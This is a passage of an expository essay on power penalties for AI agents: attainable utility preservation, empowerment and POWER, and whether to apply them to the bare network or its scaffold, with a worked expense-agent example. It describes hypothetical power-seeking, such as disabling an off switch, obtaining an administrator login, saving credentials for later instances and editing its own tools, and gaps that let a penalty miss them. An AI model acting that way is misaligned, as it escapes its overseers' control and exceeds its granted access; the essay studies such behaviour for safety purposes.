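# Power penalties on AI: the bare model or the scaffolded system

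## Power penalties and the things they could be attached to

A power penalty reduces an AI system's reward in proportion to how much an action changes what the system could achieve. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to keep capable systems from accumulating resources and influence that nobody meant them to have. Much of the founding work dealt with a single program moving around a small simulated world, so it was clear what "the system" was. The AI agents that companies sell in 2026 combine a trained neural network with a good deal of ordinary software, and often run several copies of the network at once. The designer of a penalty for such an agent has to decide whether to measure the power of the network alone or of the network together with everything around it. Very little published work addresses this choice directly, so much of what anyone can say about it has to come from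 the definitions.

### Why penalize power at all

The case for power penalties begins with how hard it is to write down what people want. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a machine that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because its designers never thought to mention credit cards. They could add a rule about credit cards, but they would always have forgotten some other object.

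Large harms may have more in common than small ones. Turner retells a thought experiment of Marvin Minsky's in which an AI, told to prove a mathematical conjecture, turns the whole planet into computing hardware because more hardware raises its chance of finding the proof. Almost any other ambitious goal would lead to a plan that starts the same way, with acquiring resources and making sure that nobody can switch the machine off. This idea, that the best way to achieve most objectives involves gaining power, is called instrumental convergence. If nearly all of the worst outcomes require these first steps, a designer can penalize the steps without knowing the AI's goal or having a full account of human values. Turner proved versions of the claim for idealized decision problems, where most reward functions favour staying active and keeping options open. The proofs don't establish how closely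 a trained language model resembles those idealized agents.

A penalty on power hinders well-meaning agents as well as dangerous ones, because useful work takes power too. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for limiting the tools that language-model agents can reach, grants that a broad range of actions is essential for getting tasks done, but adds that the same range turns small errors into large ones. Turner says in his thesis that it contains no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

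### The vocabulary, by way of an expense claim

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an everyday example that can illustrate the technical terms. A user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photograph, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. Then software at the user's company flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap.

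The *state* is everything about the situation at that moment that affects what can happen next, including which claims have been accepted, which one was rejected, and which accounts the agent can open. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. It might ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive or, to extend Anthropic's example, ask the IT desk for an administrator login to the finance system. The *reward* is the score the designers give the agent, such as one point for each accepted claim. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts well. A *Q-value* is the total reward it can expect if it takes a particular action in that state and acts well afterwards. Requesting the administrator login has a high Q-value because the login would let the agent approve the hotel bill itself.

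To turn this into a measure of power, the designer adds some goals that nobody wants the agent to pursue, such as renaming every file in the finance archive, moving money between two budgets, or keeping the agent's own session running until Friday. Each of these is an *auxiliary reward*. The *attainable utility* for a goal is the expected reward the agent could collect if it dropped everything and pursued that goal from now on. The designer then compares each possible action with doing nothing, called the *no-op* and written ∅. Asking the user about the policy leaves the agent's prospects on all three goals about the same as doing nothing would. Getting the administrator login improves all three by a lot, so the penalty is large. The method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP, because the agent avoids the penalty only by keeping those prospects about as they were.

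AUP penalizes losses as well as gains. It would penalize an agent for wiping the shared drive, because the agent would then be far less able to achieve the archive goal. Turner includes gains, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right task, because a penalty on losses alone would not cover an agent disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch would leave it far more able to reach its goals than waiting would.

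Arbitrary goals can be a useful guide, even when chosen without regard to what people care about, because the ability to reach one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to reach others. Turner's everyday example is that a person who goes hiking cannot get to the airport as quickly, whatever the reason for wanting either. In his small test worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough.

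Those test worlds belong to an earlier period. Turner first proposed AUP in 2018 and collected the work in a 2022 thesis. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) dates the rapid development of language models that use tools from that same year. The first AUP experiments used gridworlds, boards of squares on which an agent can move in four directions or do nothing, for at most twenty steps. They tested whether the agent would reach its target without side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner or disabling its own off-switch. A version that learned its Q-values by trial and error avoided the side effect in four of the five worlds. It failed in the off-switch world because shutdown was two steps away, and comparing an action with one step of waiting captured too little of the difference. A version with a perfect simulator and nine steps of lookahead passed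 all five. Turner and his co-workers then moved to richer game-like environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, and report that AUP still worked there without hurting task performance. These results support the idea, but the agents tested could not connect tools, keep notes or start copies of themselves.

### What a present-day agent consists of

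At the centre of the expense agent is a network that takes in text or images and returns text. *Phronix* (2026) describes the model as stateless, meaning that it samples a fresh answer on every call and keeps nothing except what the calling program puts back into its input. The network alone is the *bare model*. The software around it is the *scaffold*, and the two together, along with any other running copies that work with them, make up the *scaffolded system*. Many papers and product pages from 2026 say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes that some writers separate the two words, but that in broad use a harness is everything that isn't the model. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent Claude Code uses "harness" in this broad sense, calling Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

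The software that turns a network into an agent is a loop, and *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a working one. The program first assembles a system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and attaches the tools. It then builds the current context from the conversation so far, calls the network, and checks the output. If the output is a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the result, checks whether the accumulated text has grown too long, and repeats the cycle. The loop stops when the network returns an answer instead of another request. Processing a batch of receipts might take dozens of rounds, and in each one the network receives only the context the program has given it.

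| Part | In the expense example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Reads the receipt, proposes the next step | The model's developer, through training |
| Prompt | "Never submit without the user's confirmation" | Product maker, employer or user, as editable text |
| Tools | Email, calendar, expense software | Whoever connects them and grants permission |
| Memory | A note that the hotel cap exists | Accumulates in use; the network may write it |
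| Control loop | Decides when to call the network and when to stop | Programmers of the product, who may work for another firm |
| Retries and checks | Resubmits after a timeout, confirms that the claim arrived | The same programmers, or a user who adds a test |
| Other instances | A second copy reads the restaurant bills meanwhile | The user or the agent itself, during the task |

Only the first row comes out of training, but the boundary is blurred because developers now train networks with the other rows in mind. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors as behaviours that developers increasingly build into the network's weights. So a network can be skilled at using an expense system that it has never had access to. Somebody still has to provide the login from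 outside, because training cannot put it in the weights. A login is an *affordance*, meaning a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to the AI system.

Much of the scaffold is added after the developer has finished. According to Anthropic's glossary, a user of Claude Code can add servers that supply new tools through the Model Context Protocol (an open standard for connecting AI to outside services), commands that run automatically at fixed points, and "skills", which are files of written instructions. A single launch option starts Claude Code with almost none of these additions. Liu points out that editing an instruction file changes what an agent does without any retraining, and Hugging Face notes that some scaffolds accept any company's model. A developer who trains a network under a power penalty may therefore not know which scaffold it will run in.

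Memory fits neither the "trained" nor the "added by someone else" column very well. In Claude Code, the model can write notes for itself from a user's corrections, and the start of the notes index loads at the beginning of every later session in that project, so that part of the scaffold is the network's own earlier output.

### Three candidate units

A designer could attach the penalty to the bare model, to one model in its scaffold, or to the whole group of instances (running copies of a model) that cooperate on a task.

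The developer trains and stores the bare model, and can compare it between versions. But without a loop or tools, the model can only return an output, so any claim about its power has to assume how someone will use it.

Most recent writing on agents treats the model and its scaffold together as the natural unit to study. Guo and colleagues define a language-model agent as a model layer paired with a harness, and Liu concludes that testing the model by itself is not enough to assess a deployed agent. Both works are about performance and governance, not power penalties. That a penalty should measure the model and harness together, because together they determine how well the agent does, is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

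The population is a further step, not just a bigger scaffold. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, argues that a single model in a loop with tools, context management and controls is already complete, and that using several agents is an optional design choice. Multi-agent arrangements also differ. In Claude Code, a subagent works in its own context window and reports only to the session that started it, while an "agent team" is a set of independent sessions that share a task list and message each other directly. The instances need not be identical, since Guo and colleagues allow the model layer to be a set of different networks with different strengths and costs.

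The expense agent shows how one of these units can gain power while another does not. Suppose it edits its own configuration to add the payroll system to its tools. The model in its scaffold can now do more, but a measure based only on the weights shows no change because the weights are the same. Suppose instead that it enlists five instances that are already running, each with an ordinary employee's login. No single scaffold has gained a tool, yet the group can do things that none of its members could do alone.

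The outer boundary of the unit is also open to dispute. Anthropic's paper counts the environment, including the files and systems an agent can access, among the four components of an agent. Liu treats the environment as the world in which the agent acts and places it outside the harness. For most purposes either choice will do, but a power penalty requires a definite boundary, because it applies to the power that what is inside has over what is outside.

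### Which unit, and whose estimate

The choice of unit doesn't determine who calculates the penalty. Whether it applies to the network or the whole system, an agent can estimate its own attainable utilities, as Turner's learning agents did, or another program or a person can estimate them from outside.

An outside estimator can examine a bare model, much as a tester does by sending exam questions to a network with no tools attached, although an exam measures knowledge rather than power. Outside estimators can also examine more than the weights. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses text records of what agents did to compute their *empowerment*, the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future observations or states. The measured behaviour depends on both the language model and its prompt, which can include memories and written-out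 reasoning. Wang and colleagues include more of the scaffold. They define power as the set of tools available in a given state, and a separate model on the tool server predicts which tools would lead to unsafe outcomes. The server then withholds those tools before the agent makes its next choice. This method filters tools rather than penalising reward, but the estimator is clearly separate from the agent and has access to the full catalogue of tools.

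The split between actor and estimator goes back to the gridworlds, where Turner's planning agents took their auxiliary Q-values from a different agent that had learned them by trial and error.

Conversely, a network can estimate the power of a system much larger than itself. The expense agent's prompt may list its tools, its permissions and the command for starting another instance, and a designer could ask the network how much more that whole system could accomplish with an administrator login. The estimate may be inaccurate, though. *Phronix* stresses that the harness decides what input the model receives at each step, so the network would have to guess at any tool, retry rule or second instance that the scaffold never includes in that input.

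## What each measure of power takes as its unit

Anyone estimating an agent's power, including the agent itself, needs a definition of power. Researchers have proposed several. Some describe the options that a situation would offer any agent placed in it, while others describe what one particular agent does with those options. Of the four measures below, only effective empowerment comes from work on language-model agents, so the claims about how the other three apply to scaffolds are inferences from their definitions.

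### Empowerment

An agent has control, on this view, to the extent that its choices make a difference that it can later observe. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, measured this with a concept from the theory of communication. They divide the situation into the agent's actuators (whatever it acts through), its sensors, and the rest of the system, including the environment. The path from actions to later sensor readings then works like a telephone line, with a sequence of actions going in at one end and a reading coming out at the other. The *mutual information* between the two, written I, is the number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. Empowerment is the largest value this can take:

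empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading after the last of them, and p(aⁿ) gives the probability of choosing each possible sequence. Information theorists call the maximum the *capacity* of the channel. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states that the maximization covers every possible way of choosing the inputs, while the channel stays fixed.

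The agent's skill therefore does not affect the result. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in *Empowerment* (2013), a survey of the work that followed, that the calculation assumes a controller free to act in any way. A highly skilled network and a random-number generator have the same empowerment if they are connected to the same actuators and sensors in the same world. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats this as deliberate, calling empowerment a capability of the whole system that is "not meant to score a particular controller implementation".

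Salge and colleagues show that when each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach. Suppose the expense agent can leave a claim submitted, saved as a draft, withdrawn or forwarded to a manager, and can tell these four outcomes apart. Its empowerment over the claim is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it is then connected to a budgeting tool that lets it charge the claim to any of four budgets, it can reach 4 × 4 = 16 distinguishable outcomes, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Empowerment doubles although the network's weights are unchanged, and it would double even if the network never used the tool.

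In a similar early experiment, described in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put an agent on an endless grid where, at each step, it could move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. In five steps it could reach 61 cells, which gives about 5.93 bits. Adding a pushable box raised this to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also influence where the box ended up. But the gain appeared only when the agent's sensor reported the box's position. An agent that sensed only its own position stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere on the grid.

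Klyubin and colleagues found the same dependence on sensors when they varied the actuators. In the first of their two papers, an agent with a 16-state sensor, starting 20 cells from a signal source, had 2.807 bits of empowerment with short jumps and 4 bits with longer ones, the most its sensor can carry. So if the scaffold hides from the expense agent which budget it has charged, the budgeting tool adds nothing to the agent's empowerment, even though it still moves real money. That is a serious gap in a safety measure, because people care about an agent's effects whether or not the agent sees them. A designer can close the gap by choosing a different set of outcomes to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes such a choice in its definition of empowerment, as a "sensor" that picks out the relevant parts of the future state.

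The designer also has to decide what counts as one action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, which set out AUP, object that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". For a language-model agent, an action could be a fragment of a word, a tool call or a whole session, so what the agent can reach in five steps depends heavily on the choice. A tool that does in one call what used to take five clicks raises one-step empowerment even if it makes no new outcome possible.

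### Effective empowerment

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* replaces the best possible way of choosing actions with the way the agent actually chooses them:

effective empowerment = average over sₜ of I(aₜ; s′ | sₜ)

In this formula, sₜ is a state the agent encounters, aₜ is the action it takes there, and s′ is a state it reaches some random number of steps later, with nearer times more likely. The information term is the average of log₂ [P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) / P(s′ | sₜ)], which compares the probability of the later state when the action is known with its probability when it isn't. If the agent's actions don't affect which states come later, the ratio is always 1 and the effective empowerment is zero.

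There is no maximization here, so the result depends on the agent's *policy*, which *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* writes as π(a | s, P), the probability of action a in state s given the prompt P. The policy influences which states the agent encounters, which action it takes there, and what it does between that action and the later state. Changing the model, the prompt or the memory can alter all three. A tool instead changes what the world does in response to an action.

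The two kinds of empowerment can differ widely, as the expense agent shows. Suppose it submits 97% of claims and chooses each of the other three outcomes 1% of the time. Its effective empowerment one step ahead is about 0.24 bits, while its capacity is 2 bits. If somebody connects the budgeting tool and the network never uses it, capacity rises to 4 bits but effective empowerment stays at 0.24. If somebody then rewrites the prompt so that the agent spreads its choices evenly over all sixteen outcomes, effective empowerment also rises to 4 bits, with the same weights and tools. The language-model tests also showed a gap between effective empowerment and capacity, which widened as the puzzles grew harder.

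This sensitivity to behaviour is a problem if the measure is used in a penalty. Observing the future can't reveal more about an action than was uncertain beforehand, so an agent that always does the same thing in a given state has an effective empowerment of zero there, even if that thing is taking over the finance system. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* avoids this in practice by giving its agents many different goals, which makes their actions vary, but the result then depends partly on which goals the tester chose. However, the paper defines its measure over the underlying state of the environment, not over what the agent observes, so in principle it covers effects that the agent never sees.

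*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) expresses ordinary empowerment as a function of the environment and the set of action distributions that the agent may choose from. As a middle course, a designer could restrict that set to the distributions that a particular network would produce under some prompt, then take the maximum. This measure would reflect the network's abilities without depending on its current prompt, although searching over all prompts would be hard.

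### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and put their measure in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word. They work with a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a rule giving the probability of each next state. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Let V(s, R) be the total discounted reward that a perfect agent starting in state s could expect for a goal R. Then:

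POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In one of their small examples, each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The best of k random draws averages k/(k + 1), so a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has 2/3. If the expense agent can settle on any one of four outcomes, its POWER is 0.8. With the budgeting tool it can settle on any one of sixteen, and its POWER rises to about 0.94, again without any change to the weights. This rise is much smaller than the doubling in bits, because extra options add little once the best available one is already good.

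Since V assumes a perfect agent, POWER fully counts options that this network could never use. A model that cannot operate the budgeting tool scores the same as one that operates it flawlessly. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over to them. Overcounting has some advantage for safety, since the figure will still hold when the developer installs a better network next month. But a penalty based on POWER would penalize today's network for options it cannot use. Their paper includes an appendix that relaxes the assumption of optimality, and Turner's thesis has one on "sub-optimal POWER". An obvious way to relax the assumption is to replace V with the reward that the actual system would collect if told to pursue R, so that the measure again depends on the model, the prompt and the memory.

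POWER also counts options that the agent could easily get. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can reliably move from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of those states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.996, the default in the AUP gridworlds, the difference is at most 0.004. So if the expense agent has permission to connect and disconnect the budgeting tool whenever it likes, its POWER is almost the same with the tool as without it. The jump from 0.8 to 0.94 happens only if the agent couldn't connect the tool itself beforehand.

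Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits these decision problems better than empowerment does. They construct two situations with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. POWER has its own arbitrary input, the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to sit in a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER.

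### Attainable utility preservation

AUP assigns a number to an action. With the auxiliary rewards numbered by i, its penalty is:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then receives its ordinary reward minus a weighted version of the penalty:

penalized reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Turner and colleagues usually set scale(s) to the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a fraction of what the agent could attain after waiting. They loosely interpret the weight λ, which the designer chooses, as the designer's belief about how badly the ordinary reward might be misspecified. In their gridworlds, the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1, because reaching the goal ended the episode and, with it, all chance of earning the auxiliary rewards.

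Suppose the expense agent can connect the budgeting tool only now, and the auxiliary goals assign random rewards to the sixteen outcomes. Connecting the tool raises the average attainable utility from 0.8 to about 0.94, in the same units as before. This increase is about 18% of what the agent could attain by waiting, so with Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.12 points of reward. An accepted claim earns one point, so the agent would still connect the tool if that led to one more accepted claim.

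The penalty nearly vanishes if the tool will still be available on the next step. Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the value of waiting for one step and then acting perfectly. A perfect agent would connect the tool on the next step whenever a goal required it, so waiting delays it by only one step. The same weakness made the learning agent fail in the off-switch gridworld. In Turner and colleagues' calculation, disabling the switch draws a penalty of 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996.

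AUP does not penalize an agent for gaining a tool that it would receive whatever it did, because the tool raises both Q-values equally. That is reasonable for a method meant to discourage agents from taking power, but it means AUP gives no warning about an agent whose employer has already given it the entire finance system.

The Q in the formula stands for two different things. The *ideal* Q-value is the reward that perfect pursuit of the goal would bring, and like V it depends only on the states, the actions, the rewards and the way the world responds. A *learned* Q-value is an estimate of that number. In Turner and colleagues' algorithm, the learner stores a value for each state and action. After every step, it moves the stored value towards the reward it just received plus γ times the best value stored for the next state. They prove that these values converge, but in their experiments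 the learner had 6,000 episodes in one small world with five actions. The estimates depend on the learner and can include errors about things it never tried. Two designers could apply the same AUP formula to the same expense agent and get different penalties for connecting the budgeting tool, if one used the network's own estimates and the other used those of a separate program that has seen the tool in use.

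### Three changes to the same agent

The table applies the definitions to three changes that happen to real agents, assuming that the designer counts the tool's effects among the outcomes and that the network chooses the actions.

| Measure | A tool is added | The weights are swapped | A second instance starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Rises if new outcomes become distinguishable | No change | Depends on whether the instance is part of the agent or of its world |
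| Effective empowerment | Changes only if the agent's behaviour or its effects change | Usually changes | Depends on the same choice, and on how both instances behave |
| POWER | Rises if the tool offers new outcomes and was out of reach before | No change | Depends on the same choice |
| AUP with ideal Q | Penalty if the agent's action brings the tool, none if it would arrive anyway | No change | Penalty if the agent's action starts it and this changes what the agent could attain |
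| AUP with learned Q | Penalty only if the learned values reflect the tool | Changes if the network supplies the values | Penalty only if the learned values reflect the instance |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. If the designer treats both instances as one agent, the standard method applies, because several actuators can always be written as a single combined one, as Salge and colleagues note. Two instances that each control a separate claim with four outcomes can bring about sixteen joint outcomes, or 4 bits, which matches the budgeting tool's figure. But this figure assumes common direction, and two independent instances may not act as one. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* warns that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

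The designer can instead treat the second instance as part of the first one's world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does this for a person working alongside a robot. It calculates the person's empowerment with the robot's behaviour averaged into the channel. A second instance that follows the first one's instructions can then raise the first one's empowerment. An instance that handles its own claims may leave it at 2 bits, and one that keeps overwriting the first one's entries will lower it. The "no change" entries for swapped weights also need a qualification here. If both instances run on the same weights, swapping those weights changes the first instance's world, so even a measure that ignores the controller's skill can change.

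The boundary between network and scaffold raises the same difficulty even with a single instance. Suppose the scaffold holds a login that could produce all sixteen outcomes, but its filter passes on only four kinds of request from the network. Drawing the boundary around the network makes the filter part of the channel, so the empowerment is 2 bits. If the boundary instead encloses the whole scaffolded system, the actions include everything the login permits, and the empowerment is 4 bits. Both calculations are correct. A designer who thinks the network might get the filter changed has a reason to prefer the larger figure, but whether it might is a judgement about the software and the people who run it.

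Salge and colleagues note that applying empowerment to AI without a robot body requires "a clear interface between an agent and the world". A robot's body more or less provides one, but for a scaffolded system the designer must supply it. The same is true of the other three measures. POWER and AUP start from a given set of states and actions, and effective empowerment starts from a given policy. AUP also needs a no-op and a set of auxiliary rewards. All four formulas take the system's boundary as an input and don't determine where it should go.

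## What a model's own value estimates can and cannot register

Suppose a designer wants the penalty to cover the whole scaffolded system but lets the network supply the Q-values. This avoids building a separate estimator, since the network already processes each step of the task. It works only if the network's estimates reflect the options that the scaffold creates. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of when they do, so the expense-agent cases here are inferred from the AUP formula and use made-up figures.

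### Two estimates and a difference

For each auxiliary goal, AUP needs two estimates, one for the action and one for the no-op, and the gap between them goes into the penalty:

gap = |Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, ∅)|

The hats mark estimates. An option counts only if it changes the two estimates by different amounts. A tool that would arrive anyway does not count, because it raises both equally. Nor does an option that the estimator has no information about, because it raises neither.

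A language model returns text, so the designer also needs a way to get numbers out of it. The simplest way is to ask for a percentage. Another is to train an additional output, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Choosing Before Acting* for agents that make long series of tool calls. Their estimator reads the user's request, the earlier calls and their results, and one candidate call, then estimates the probability that the task will succeed if the agent makes that call. This is nearly a Q-value for a goal worth one point on completion, except that a Q-value assumes the agent acts well afterwards, while the success rates in Li and colleagues' logs depend on what the agents actually did next.

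Suppose the expense agent's auxiliary goal is to move money between two budgets by Friday, for one point. If a later point counts as much as an earlier one, the goal's Q-value for each action is the probability of earning that point after taking the action.

### Tools the network has used or read about

The most favourable case is a tool that the network used in training. Suppose the developer trained it on many finance tasks, some with the budgeting tool and some without. The network might then estimate the chance of moving the money at 0.30 without the tool and 0.70 with it. If this is the agent's only chance to connect the tool, the estimate is 0.70 for connecting it and 0.30 for doing nothing, so the penalty is 0.40 before scaling, as the designer wanted.

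Whether a network's value estimates register what a tool adds depends on whether its training included the tool's absence. A network that always had the tool has had no chance to learn what it would lose without it, and training on tool use can make this worse. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on tasks that call for tools. Copies saved every 100 steps were tested on prompts where the right tool was missing or the only tool on offer was irrelevant. As the model's reward on the training tasks rose, so did its rate of hallucinated tool use. If a network's value estimates had the same fault, it would put the chance of moving the money at 0.70 even without the tool, and connecting the tool would seem to change nothing. This is a risk the experiment did not test, because it measured the model's behavior and not its value estimates.

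A tool added after training is harder for the network to value. The network was not trained on this particular tool, but it may have learned about similar ones, and the scaffold can put a description in the prompt. A description such as "moves funds between any two budgets" gives the network enough information to raise its estimate, while "budget helper" does not. The size of the penalty then depends on wording that the tool's supplier wrote for some other purpose, and a supplier who wanted a small penalty would have a reason to understate what the tool can do. If the scaffold shows the description only once the tool is connected, the network has to estimate the value of connecting it from little more than a name.

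Better descriptions of what tools do would help, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites recent work arguing that information about a tool's effects belongs in its interface. A network could also ask for details before giving an estimate, but it may not do so unprompted. In the same paper's experiments, none of the trained variants learned to ask when a task did not specify which contact the user meant.

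### A saved login

Some effects never reach the network. Suppose that while filing a claim, the expense agent has one chance to save an administrator login to a settings file. A scheduler program, which starts new instances at fixed times, reads this file and gives each one the login. The network's input doesn't mention the scheduler.

The network estimates a 0.30 chance of moving the money whether or not it saves the login, so the penalty is 0. But saving the login raises the system's attainable value from 0.30 to 0.80, because tomorrow's instances will be able to move the money directly. A penalty based on the system's values would be 0.50 before scaling. With AUP's usual scaling and a λ of 0.67, this comes to about 1.1 points, slightly more than the agent earns for an accepted claim. If the agent needed to save the login to get one more claim accepted, this penalty would deter it, but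 the penalty based on the network's estimates would not. Raising λ wouldn't change that, because the network-based penalty would still be zero.

More training might not help either. The learning rule that Turner and colleagues used bases each update on the reward just received and the next state. If the agent cannot observe the saved login afterwards, the next state looks the same whether it saved the login or waited, so the rule pulls both values towards the same target. The two estimates could still be equal after thousands of episodes in which later instances moved the money. A method that credits each action with the final outcome of the run could do better. Li and colleagues computed some of their training values this way, as the share of logged runs that succeeded after a given tool call. For the saved login, the logs would have to include the work of the instances that started the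 next day.

Whether the network's zero is an error depends on the unit being measured. If "attainable utility" means what this one instance could accomplish by itself, 0.30 is the right answer both times. It is wrong only as a measure of the whole system. To get the system's figure, a designer has to include the scheduler in the prompt and ask what the whole system could achieve. If the prompt described the scheduler fully but asked only about the network's own prospects, 0.30 could still be correct both times.

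### Retries that the network never chooses

The scaffold often runs a failed step again without consulting the network. Suppose it makes up to ten attempts at a goal, each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a perfect checker stops the process at the first success. The system fails only if all ten attempts fail, so its chance of success is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The network produces one attempt at a time, so unless the prompt mentions the retries, the natural estimate for it to return is p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The table compares an action that helps with a hard goal to one that helps with an easier goal. Each raises the chance of success per attempt. The scaled penalty is the gap between the value of acting and the value of doing nothing, divided by the value of doing nothing.

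| | Hard goal | Easier goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in one attempt, without and with the action | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Chance in ten attempts, without and with the action | 0.096 and 0.263 | 0.893 and 0.972 |
| Gap from the network's estimates | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gap for the system | 0.167 | 0.079 |
| Scaled penalty from the network's estimates | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Scaled penalty for the system | 1.75 | 0.089 |

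The bare model's gap is about eight times too small for the hard goal and slightly too large for the easier one. When success is rare, ten attempts multiply the chance of success by nearly ten, so they multiply any improvement by almost as much. But when success is common, ten attempts already achieve the goal most of the time, which leaves little to gain. For small improvements, ten attempts switch from enlarging the gap to shrinking it when p, the chance of success on one attempt, is about 0.23. No fixed correction works, because multiplying by eight to correct the penalty for the hard goal would make the penalty for the easier goal about ten times too large.

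AUP's usual scaling changes the pattern of errors but does not remove the problem. The bare model's scaled penalty is roughly right for the hard goal (2.0 when it should be 1.75) but more than five times too large for the easier one. Retries raise both the value of doing nothing and the value of acting, so the scale and the gap between these values both grow, but at different rates.

The agent might also be able to change the number of retries. If it edits a setting so that the scaffold makes a hundred attempts at the hard goal instead of ten, the chance of success in each attempt stays at 0.01 and the network's two estimates stay equal, but the system's chance of reaching the goal rises from 0.096 to 0.634.

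A designer could mention the retry limit in the prompt, and the arithmetic is easy enough for a current model. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the checker is perfect, and real scaffolds may not meet these assumptions. Attempts by the same network may well fail for the same reason. If all ten always succeed or fail together, they are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt, and the bare model's estimate is right. A perfect checker is plausible when the finance system itself accepts or rejects a transfer, but much less plausible when the network reviews its own work.

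### What the convergence proof assumes

Turner and colleagues proved that AUP's learned penalty converges. Their proof relies on a standard theorem that Q-learning, the trial-and-error method they used, eventually finds the ideal Q-values. Suppose there are N auxiliary goals and every learned value is within ε/(2N) of its ideal value. The penalty adds up N gaps, each between two learned values, so it is within ε of its own limit.

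The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions and a fixed rule for moving between states. The learner must also keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, while choosing the best actions more and more often, and must shrink its corrections on a suitable schedule. A language-model agent's state includes the text in its context, which could take so many forms that the agent would never encounter most of them.

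More important for scaffolds, the estimates converge to the values for the environment where learning took place. A new tool adds actions, and a scheduler changes which states follow from an action. Either one creates a different decision problem with different ideal Q-values, and the theorem does not guarantee that the old estimates are close to them. The theorem would apply again if learning restarted in the new environment, but a network whose weights stay fixed after release cannot relearn. The saved login raises a more basic problem, because the theorem assumes that the learner observes the state.

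The same reasoning shows roughly how accurate the estimates need to be. If each one is wrong by at most 0.05, the gap for a single goal can be wrong by as much as 0.10, when one estimate is too high and the other too low. An error that large is five times the gap of 0.02 between the network's estimates for the hard goal.

### Errors that cancel

If both estimates are wrong in the same direction by the same amount, no harm results. Write each estimate as the true value plus an error. Then, before taking its size, the estimated difference is:

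true difference + error(s, a) − error(s, ∅)

Suppose the true chances are 0.30 for waiting and 0.50 for acting, and the network overestimates both by 0.20. It returns 0.50 and 0.70, but the difference between them is still correct at 0.20. General overconfidence therefore matters less to this penalty than an error specific to one action. The saved login example has the second kind of error, since the network's estimate is correct for waiting but 0.50 too low for saving the login.

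The cancellation has limits. The scale is itself an inflated estimate, so in this example the scaled penalty is 0.40 instead of the true 0.67. And because probabilities cannot exceed 1, a network whose estimate of success is already close to 1 can barely raise it when an action makes success more likely, so extreme overconfidence shrinks every gap towards zero.

### How well models predict their own success

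Researchers have tested how accurately language models predict whether they will succeed at a task. Predicting success is a different skill from estimating power, but the tests show how reliable a model's stated probabilities are.

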